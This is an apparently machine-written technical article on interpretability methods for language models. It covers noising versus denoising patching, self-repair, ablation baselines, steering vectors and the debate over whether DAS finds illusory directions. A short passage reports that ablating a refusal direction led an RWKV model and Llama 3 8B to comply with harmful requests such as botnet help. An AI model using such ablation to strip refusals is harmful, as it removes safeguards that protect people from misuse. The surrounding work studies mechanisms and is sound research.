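A researcher can tell AND and OR gates apart if they respond differently to the two kinds of patching. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, do this for the edges of a circuit, which carry one component's output to another's input. They add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs' contributions. Patching one input of an ADDER gate has a partial effect in both directions.

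Their procedure runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges that only noising finds are AND edges, edges that only denoising finds are OR edges, and edges that both find are ADDER edges. They applied the procedure to GPT-2 small, a 2019 model still used in circuit research, with three algorithms and three tasks. The best-known task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

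As a check, they removed one or both of two edges into the same receiving component and measured how much effect that component still had on the output. The unit is KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

| Edges left in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

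The pattern matches the definitions almost perfectly, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the sorting had already selected AND edges for mattering when noised alone and OR edges for not mattering. The zeros in the last row follow from the setup, because the receiving component has no clean input left.

A better test is to remove the whole circuit and see whether the model can still do the task. If the circuit contains only one edge of each OR gate, the other edge remains in the model and keeps the behavior going. Chen and colleagues compared circuits with the same number of edges, so that a larger circuit had no advantage. Lower accuracy after removal means the circuit was more complete. For IOI and circuits of 1,000 edges:

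| Algorithm | Noising only | Denoising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (tests edges one by one) | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP (estimates effects from gradients) | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning (learns which edges to keep) | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Denoising alone achieves most of this improvement. Combining it with noising still helps, because circuits from denoising alone were clearly worse at reproducing the model's output when run on their own, while the combined circuits did about as well as those from noising. This fits Chen and colleagues' derivation from the gates. The smallest circuit that can do the task contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the task contains every OR edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each AND gate. "The circuit" for a task can therefore mean two different sets of edges, depending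 on which test it has to pass.

Combining the directions also made the results more repeatable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, using both directions lowered the average disagreement by about 22 edges with ACDC and 90 with Edge Pruning. When a noising search needs only one edge from an OR gate, its search order or starting values determine which one it keeps.

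The gates found in the IOI task also make some sense. Edges into an AND gate tended to come from heads with different functions. For example, induction heads, which help the model notice that a name has appeared before, needed input both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that look at the previous token. Edges into an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, which can back each other up.

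The labels deserve some caution because they depend on the circuit sizes the researcher sets. If the noising circuit has many more edges than the denoising circuit, ADDER edges end up in the AND group. Chen and colleagues made the two circuits the same size, after finding that the best ratio was between 1.03 and 1.12 to 1. The share of each gate also varied with the algorithm. ACDC found about as many edges of each kind, while Edge Pruning found far more ADDER edges.

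The three labels also don't cover every gate. Chen and colleagues name XOR, which is active when exactly one of its two inputs is, as a case their method cannot capture. Another is the three-input majority gate, which is active when at least two of its inputs are. A method that tests each edge with all the others in their starting state would miss all three inputs. ACDC permanently removes an edge once it seems unimportant, so it would discard the first input. The other two would then matter in both directions, and the sorting rule would label them an ADDER gate.

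### Interactions hidden by patching one component at a time

Gates are all or nothing, whereas most components of a real model have effects of every size. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replace the gates with a quantity that a researcher can measure. A mediator is anything that carries part of an effect from cause to outcome, such as an attention head between the prompt and the answer. For one component and one pair of prompts, there are four runs to compare: clean, corrupted, noised (the clean run with the corrupted component) and denoised (the corrupted run with the clean component). With Y for the score, such as a logit difference:

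- Noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(noised)
- Denoising effect = Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)
- Interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

In the causal mediation literature, the noising effect is the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect. The interaction measures how much a component's influence depends on whether the rest of the model runs on the clean or the corrupted prompt.

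If ideal gates score 1 when active and 0 when not, the interaction is +1 for an input to an AND gate (1 − 0), −1 for an input to an OR gate (0 − 1), and 0 for an input to an ADDER gate. It is also 0 for an input to a majority gate, because both effects are zero, so agreement between the two directions does not by itself mean that a component works independently of the others.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction has the form

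INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, which includes the rest of the residual stream. H̄ is the average curvature of the remaining computation over the region between the four runs. If the later layers only added up their inputs, H̄ would be zero and the two directions would always agree. Otherwise the disagreement can grow with the distance between the prompts.

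Noising and denoising can rank attention heads differently. The researchers ranked all heads by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, and 0.509 when it used three different names so that none was repeated. The rankings differed more in larger models, with a correlation of 0.15 on IOI in GPT-2 medium.

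A researcher can get the two directions to agree by picking prompts that are nearly the same, but patching can then miss relevant heads. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising (the published IOI circuit has 26 heads). One of them ranks second with three different names. The swapped prompts still contain a repeated name, so much of what these heads detect is the same in both runs and patching them changes little.

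The heads that denoising and noising rank differently fall into recognizable groups. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and the strongest of them, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), shows the OR pattern in a real model. Across 1,000 prompt pairs, denoising it raised the logit difference by 2.58 on average, the largest effect of any head, but noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Heads that detect repetition show the AND pattern. Nine of them rank between 2nd and 26th by noising but between 19th and 139th by denoising, because finding a repeated name does nothing unless the other heads are set up to use it.

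Patching single heads also fails to predict what happens when a researcher patches several at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the effect of noising a set of components is the sum of the individual noising effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more:

Effect of noising the set = Σ (individual effects) + Σ (interactions of pairs, triples and larger groups)

In the majority gate, the individual effects are all 0. Each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1, because noising two inputs breaks the behavior and noising either alone does not. The triple has an interaction of −2, which corrects for counting the same failure three times. The total is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, the full effect of noising all three inputs. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the second sum has about 67 million terms, which is too many to measure.

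A few large groups are manageable, however, and they gave an odd result in GPT-2 small:

| Heads noised | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Noising every head did less damage than noising the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is working, since noising them then lowers performance by 1.44. When the circuit is noised, they push the model toward the wrong name, and noising them as well recovers about 1.08. Researchers can say whether these heads contribute to the task only after specifying the state of the rest of the model.

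### What a disagreement reveals

If noising a component breaks the behavior but denoising it does not bring the behavior back, the behavior depends on that component and others. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) shows how many components can be involved. It studies how three vision-language models predict directional relations in images. In one of them, Ministral, ablating seven attention heads, or 0.8% of the heads in its language model, left less than 10% of the original performance. But keeping only a small set of heads did not preserve the behavior in any of the models, which needed 71% to 100% of their heads to retain more than half of their performance. The seven heads are essential parts of a computation that involves most of the model, but a paper that reported only the first result could easily have presented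 them as the whole mechanism.

Conversely, if denoising has an effect and noising does not, this suggests that several components can substitute for one another, so the researcher should noise them in groups. Self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablated one, is an OR gate of this kind. Researchers who use only noising are most likely to dismiss a component that matters when self-repair occurs.

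If patching works in both directions, the size of the effect helps distinguish an ADDER input from a bottleneck like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit. Patching a bottleneck moves the output nearly all the way from one run's result to the other's, while patching one input of a sum moves it only part of the way. If patching works in neither direction, the component may be irrelevant or may belong to something like a majority gate, and only patching it together with others can distinguish these cases. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, which is feasible to test, but testing pairs would miss a gate that needs three inputs to change at once.

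The disagreement does not show which other components are involved, and guessing from their names can go wrong. The original study of the IOI circuit identified a set of backup name mover heads, which seemed to take over when the name movers failed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the name movers and tested four backup heads that behave much like name movers and have the negative interaction of an OR input. Three of the four had almost the same effect as before, with a change of at most 0.02, although both properties suggest that each head should matter more without the name movers. The effect of a different backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, though it had shown only a slight interaction of −0.07 when tested alone.

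## When only suppression is tested

An ablation experiment without an induction test can mislead in two ways. The behavior may survive even though the component normally helps produce it, or it may disappear even though the component has no particular connection to it.

### Self-repair

Researchers first saw behavior survive an ablation in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, where backup heads seemed to take over for the three ablated name movers.

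Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. (A component's direct contribution is what its own output adds to the score, excluding its influence on later components.) A researcher who saw only the 11% loss would conclude that the name movers hardly matter.

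McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same pattern in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the drop in that logit after ablating the layer. The drop was usually smaller than the contribution, though they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of an input. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they compensated for about 70% of the lost logit.

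Heimersheim and Nanda find some reassurance in that figure, because the remaining 30% of a large contribution is usually still visible. That would be enough if every component lost the same share, since the ranking of components would not change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that the share varies a great deal. They ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text and computed

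self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount differed widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked the name mover head L9H9 through fine-tuning and found that its self-repair grew, so the same ablation could understate the head's role more afterward.

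The original IOI study suggested that dropout might explain why the model had backups. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for having backups. But DeepMind had trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues could only speculate about why it would still develop protection against ablations that it never encounters in use.

### Backups and counterweights

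Some self-repair happens without any backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat the figure as rough. The rescaling explains why even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, where no later head or MLP could compensate.

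A researcher can also measure self-repair because a later component was already counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Since the head's direct contribution was 1, the measured self-repair is 0.7, although no component has replaced that contribution. *Copy Suppression* (2023) looks for the heads responsible for self-repair by comparing each later head's contribution before and after the name movers are ablated.

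Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such counterweights explain self-repair in general. They asked four models whether short factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They then changed the core's signal in steps. A strength of λ = 1 is its normal value, λ = −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each step they measured how much a later component contributed to the answer, and fitted a line:

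contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ measures how strongly the component responds to the core. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning that the components opposed the core. A backup that switches on only after a loss would instead stay flat and then jump. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two new strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response.

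This is good evidence for counterweights on one task, with the answer read from a single token, but the claim that they explain self-repair everywhere goes beyond the data. A purely linear counterweight cancels the same share of a signal whether the researcher adds or removes it, so noising and denoising should have equal effects. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising had a far larger effect than noising for L9H9. Ahmad and colleagues also found counterweights in the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads they could test fit the line, but something else must be adding to L9H9's self-repair.

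An induction test can find a head that a suppression test misses because a backup takes over, as in an OR gate. It has no such advantage when a counterweight cancels part of the head's signal. If the counterweight cancels 70%, both tests will find the remaining 30%, which is the head's true net effect.

### Ablating one feature among several

Information can also survive because the model already holds it elsewhere. *Many Are My Names* ran into this problem with SAE features for personas in Gemma 3 4B. The study compared the model's default assistant voice with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a talking dog) and with characters in stories. The researchers give two reasons why ablating a single feature rarely changed the related behavior in their preliminary check:

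- An SAE often splits one concept across several features. The researchers assume two or three per concept, based on measurements of other SAEs, so removing one leaves the rest in place.
- The model can use the same information at more than one token, with different features at each. If an ablation removes a behavior at one position, later layers can recover it from another.

They therefore added and subtracted each feature at twice its peak activation, produced 72 replies per feature, and had a language model judge the changes. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92% of replies.

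Testing both signs revealed effects that testing only one would have missed. Eleven features made the writing more literary when added. Subtracting them made it plainer and also brought back the assistant's voice. For example, the model might comment on how it would play a character instead of playing it. Ablation only reduces a feature to zero, so it cannot test what happens below zero.

Even random directions can have a consistent effect when steering is this strong. The researchers tried 50 at each of three layers, and between 40% and 72% passed the same test. But most of these effects were vague and none brought out the assistant, so the more specific findings still hold.

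The case against ablation is weaker because the study gives no figures for its preliminary check. A third possible reason for the failures is that some features accompany a behavior without the model using them. Steering cannot rule this out. Ablating the whole group of related features at every token would be a better check.

### Ablations that break too much

When an ablation removes a behavior, the component may be one that every task needs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters each. The six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, questions about the colors of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

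For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consists of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units and once with single MLP neurons, estimating the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

To allow for general damage, they compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of unit types, drawn from outside the circuit:

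necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Most circuits passed, with clearly positive scores. The researchers then ablated every circuit on every task. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own circuit, minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
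| Share of one example's selection that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 (EAP-IG), 5.4 (RelP) | 29.4 (EAP-IG), 26.8 (RelP) |

At the level of heads and MLPs, removing another task's circuit harmed performance almost as much as removing the task's own. The circuits had passed the necessity test largely because of components they shared. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (where 1 means identical), but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

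Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next, so they are poor descriptions of a task. The neuron circuit for IOI was an exception, because removing it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Another exception was the heads and MLPs that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit. These were quite specific, and removing them reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks. None of the six tasks involves writing free text, and larger models may behave differently.

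### Zero may not mean "absent"

An ablation can also break a behavior by giving a component a value that it never takes. Zero is the usual suspect. The strength scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows what can go wrong. With m the midpoint between a neuron's values on two matching statements, and Δ its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one, writing in the value v gives a strength of

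λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. For a true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4. The neuron then signals "false" four times as strongly as it does on a real false statement. For a false statement, Δ is +2 and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +4, which makes its "false" signal four times as strong. The ablation doesn't remove the neuron's information about the answer in either case.

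Replacing the value with the average, 4, gives λ = 0 in this example, but mean ablation is not neutral for every pair of statements. The formula divides by Δ, so when a pair's two values are close together, even a small gap between their midpoint and the overall average gives a large λ.

Directional ablation has the same weakness. In the earlier made-up refusal example, the average harmless prompt had a coordinate of 0 along the refusal direction, so setting the coordinate to 0 made a harmful prompt look harmless. If the averages were 10 for harmful prompts and 6 for harmless ones, setting the coordinate to 0 would overshoot the harmless average by 6, more than the difference of 4 between the two groups.

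Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, correct for this by moving the reference point. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant.) Let r be the refusal direction and r⁻ the average activation on prompts without refusal. The corrected ablation is

v' = v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻)

where proj(·) is the part of a vector that lies along r. In the example it sets the coordinate to 6 instead of 0. Adding r afterwards brings it up to 10, the average for refusals, so both tests use values that the model reaches on real prompts.

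Marshall and colleagues applied the correction to ten models. It made the most striking difference in an RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. When asked for help building a botnet, the model produced numbers and word fragments under ordinary directional ablation, and coherent instructions under the corrected version. The correction may matter less for many transformers, since Arditi and colleagues got Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests using ordinary ablation.

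### Controls that separate these cases

Matched random ablations measure general damage. Gong and colleagues used a stricter version to check whether backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in how much removing them harmed task performance, and in how much it changed the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backup heads.

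A random control will not show that a component serves every task, because a random sample contains few such components. To test for this, the researcher has to run the same ablation on other tasks, as the circuit study did, or on unrelated text. The model should normally do well on those other tasks.

If an ablation has little effect, joint ablation can show whether backups are the reason. Gong and colleagues look for them as follows:

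1. Ablate a candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate the primary heads, here the three name movers.
3. With those still ablated, ablate the candidate as well and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3.

A backup matters much more once the primary heads are gone, so its score is high. An unrelated head scores about zero. When each known backup was paired with each of the other heads, this method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating the name movers and the known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

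The researchers also tested whether the model relies on the heads they had found. They removed the name movers and held the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs so they could not compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead. The method is much less precise outside the name mover case. Across 12 tests on four kinds of circuit, its scores agreed with measured self-repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

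Repeating an experiment with a different kind of ablation checks whether the result depends on the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* did this with mean ablation. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops correlated at 0.97 with those from zero ablation, and the specificity gaps were still small, at 1.6 and 6.9 points, so its main finding does not depend on the use of zeros. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, their method separated backup heads from other heads even better, so normalization did not cause the effect.

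If zero ablation breaks a behavior and mean ablation does not, the likely cause is that zero is an unnatural value for the component, but a component that writes the same useful output on every prompt would produce the same results. Ablating the component in steps from its mean to zero helps distinguish these two explanations. If the behavior fails only at values well outside the component's normal range, the ablation shows little about what the component does on real prompts.

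## When only induction is tested

A doctor can make a leg kick by tapping below the kneecap, but people usually kick for other reasons. Similarly, a researcher who adds a vector and sees a behavior appear has found one way to cause that behavior, but the model may normally produce it another way. An induction test without a suppression test does not rule this out.

### Control and representation

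Joshi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a vector v that shifts a model toward refusal or politeness. Such an experiment shows that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where y is the model's output and do(·) means that the researcher sets the activation. In other words, v is a usable control. People often go on to say that the model "has a refusal variable", which is a claim about what happens when nobody intervenes. It means that the model computes a value along v and that later layers use this value to decide whether to refuse.

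The experiment does not establish this. v may work through a process that the model doesn't normally use, and it may also mix several concepts. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that v keeps working on other kinds of prompts, has specific effects, and combines with other interventions as the supposed variable should.

Researchers can test for mixing directly. Raj steered four models along vectors for seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and measured how each vector affected the other six behaviors. If two vectors pointed in similar directions, steering along one tended to raise the other's behavior too, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.29). The angle between the vectors barely predicted the size of the side effect (0.04). Researchers therefore have to measure side effects rather than infer them from the vectors.

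Geiger and colleagues explain the difference between control and representation using causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. A researcher replaces a variable in the algorithm with its value on another input, makes the matching activation patch in the network, and checks whether the two outputs agree. If they agree, the researcher can also control the network. The reverse does not hold, because steering can change an activation that has the same value on every input.

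Suppose some coordinate is 0 on every prompt, and adding 5 to it makes the model refuse. Patching the coordinate from one prompt into another replaces 0 with 0, which changes nothing. Changing the coordinate can cause refusal, but the model cannot be using it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Geiger and colleagues conclude that steering alone may show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons.

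### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Patching avoids that problem when the researcher copies a whole activation. Copying only the part along one direction v, of length one, is riskier:

h' = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

For this patch to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and later layers must respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that v can get each of these properties from a different, unrelated direction.

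An invented component with two coordinates, a and b, shows how. Coordinate a is 4 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate b is 0 on every request, but if it were nonzero, later layers would add 5b to the model's refusal score. The component therefore normally contributes nothing to refusal, which other components determine.

We can now patch along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2) from a harmful request, (4, 0), into a harmless one, (0, 0). The two activations differ by 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 along v, so the patch adds 2.83v = (2, 2).

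| What the researcher copies | Activation afterward | Change in refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| a alone | (4, 0) | 0 |
| b alone | (0, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (4, 0) | 0 |
| The part along v | (2, 2) | +10 |

The patch has turned a difference in *a*, which has no effect, into a change in *b*, which has an effect. Makelov and colleagues call *a* a causally disconnected direction and *b* a dormant direction.

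A suppression test on v would not expose the problem. On the harmful request, directional ablation turns (4, 0) into (2, −2) and lowers the refusal score by 10, which wrongly suggests that the model relied on v. Ablating both coordinates gives (0, 0) and leaves the score unchanged, which correctly shows that neither is necessary.

Such pairs can exist in real models, especially inside MLPs. In GPT-2 small, an MLP expands its input to 3,072 dimensions, then compresses the result to the residual stream's 768. The compression discards at least 2,304 dimensions. Some of these still vary with the prompt, so they can serve as *a*.

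Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the IOI task. Certain heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that keeps the name movers from attending to the repeated name. This signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and the original IOI study found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as a hypothesized variable would, in this case the position of the repeated name. They trained one direction in the MLP's wide activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names and sentences.

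The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The part along the learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the disconnected part of the direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
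| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three name movers do not read it when deciding where to attend.)

The residual stream direction works about equally well in all three rows. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and copying the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence about what the MLP has learned.

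These results could also mean that the component contains two real signals that cancel, since patching along the other diagonal in the two-coordinate example, (1/√2, −1/√2), changes the score by −10. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in a given MLP but find it implausible as a general account, because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which carries everything that earlier layers pass on at that position, and checking how other components write and read the direction.

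### The reply from DAS's developers

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion", arguing mainly that an obviously faithful direction can fail the same check.

A toy network from the original paper takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But if the researcher first removes the part of the third value's direction that the output ignores, the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching with it raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full change.

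This counterexample works only if the remaining vector keeps its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of one. Rescaling the vector to length one brings the output back to 5, so the third value passes the check. But then the diagonal between the first two values, which is the illusory direction in this network, passes too. Because the output is a single number, removing the ignored part always leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1), which carries the whole signal. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check works.

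Wu and colleagues' more general point is stronger. A model's activations can vary in dimensions that later layers don't use, so even a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part. If removing that part moderately weakens the effect, that is only weak evidence of an illusion. This does not explain the −8%, though, since copying the whole activation removes nothing.

They also question the experiments. Patching along the MLP direction made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still chooses the same name. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the average logit difference in this experiment started at about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7%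 is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with such an effect would be enough to change the answer.

A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other fact, and that it aligns the model with an uninteresting algorithm that just returns the other prompt's answer.

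The two groups agree on more than the dispute suggests, including where GPT-2 computes name position. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching in the residual stream changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases, compared with 4% for patching in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about name position. They also expect directions like the one in layer 8 to be common, but regard them as facts about the geometry of activations.

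### Parasite features

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats the dormant pathway as one case of a wider problem, in which an intervention activates directions that are inactive when the model runs normally. It separates harmless cases from "pernicious" ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds test cases in which the pernicious interventions are known and scores methods for detecting them.

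The problem can arise even without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe interventions that join a direction that separates the inputs to another that changes the output. The model may well use both, but for separate purposes. They prove that, if both directions are clean enough, an invertible linear map can always link them so that patching appears to confirm a variable combining the two.

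No English speaker would propose that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether its verb is singular or plural, and Pythia-1B does not write "the woman next to the counter are". Yet a trained intervention that patched in gender moved the model toward plural verbs.

Their other case looks much more reasonable. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the ones column to the tens column, and a language model might do something similar. If it does, patching in the "carry" variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained such an intervention in Llama 3.1 8B with a map slightly more flexible than the rotation DAS normally uses. This intervention changed the answers as predicted much more consistently than a rotation did.

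The map used a plane in activation space. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of this plane, but moving prompts along the other diagonal changed the model's answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, and each prompt already lay in the region that produced its own answer.

Sutter and colleagues then tested suppression by ablating the whole plane. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at 99.1% on average. Addition barely depended on the plane, even though patching it could control the answer. They acknowledge that self-repair might hide some dependence. Even so, a paper that reported only the patching result would have claimed to have found the carry variable.

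### Comparing a part with the whole

The two-coordinate example suggests comparing the effect of patching a part with the effect of patching the whole activation. Copying the part along v changed the refusal score by 10, while copying the whole activation changed nothing. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make this comparison systematically in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching along the two diagonals changes the score by +10 and −10, which add up to 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the remainder moves the output in the opposite direction.

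At 16,489 of 18,221 sites in six small models, patching the learned DAS direction changed the output significantly more than patching the whole activation. A site is one region of the sentence at one layer. In one case, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge whether a movie review was positive or negative. Patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer 9% as far as changing the entire review did, while patching only the part along the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

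At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but the whole activation had no significant effect, even when the researchers also patched another region of the same layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that this resembles the illusion Makelov and colleagues described. The problem is widespread but mostly minor, since the median effect was 4% of the effect of changing the entire input. About three quarters of the total effect came from changes in how later heads distributed their attention. A learned direction can make a head attend to a position that would otherwise have received little attention.

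The excess comes largely from how researchers train the direction, because the usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation, the directions came close to that effect at most sites. A plain difference in means, which involves no such training, also came close on nearly all of their tasks. That result is somewhat reassuring about the refusal vector and other steering vectors computed the same way, at least when a researcher patches along them. Adding a large multiple of such a vector can still push the model into states it never reaches by itself.

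Patching the whole activation takes only a few extra runs per pair of prompts. If a learned direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, the extra effect is not evidence about what the model normally does.

### What matched controls rule out

The steering vectors that Raj tested come from contrastive activation addition, which is steering with a difference in means over paired examples. At each of the 109 settings described earlier, where their average gain was 12.4 percentage points, Raj drew 20 vectors for each of the three matched controls:

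| Control | Average gain, in percentage points | Settings where the real vector beat nearly all the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction, same length | 0.1 | 105 of 109 |
| Same examples, labels shuffled | 0.1 | 79 of 109 |
| Random direction, same disruption of unrelated prompts | 0.3 | 92 of 109 |

("Nearly all" means above the 97.5th percentile of the controls. With only 20 controls, this is a rough guide rather than a significance test.)

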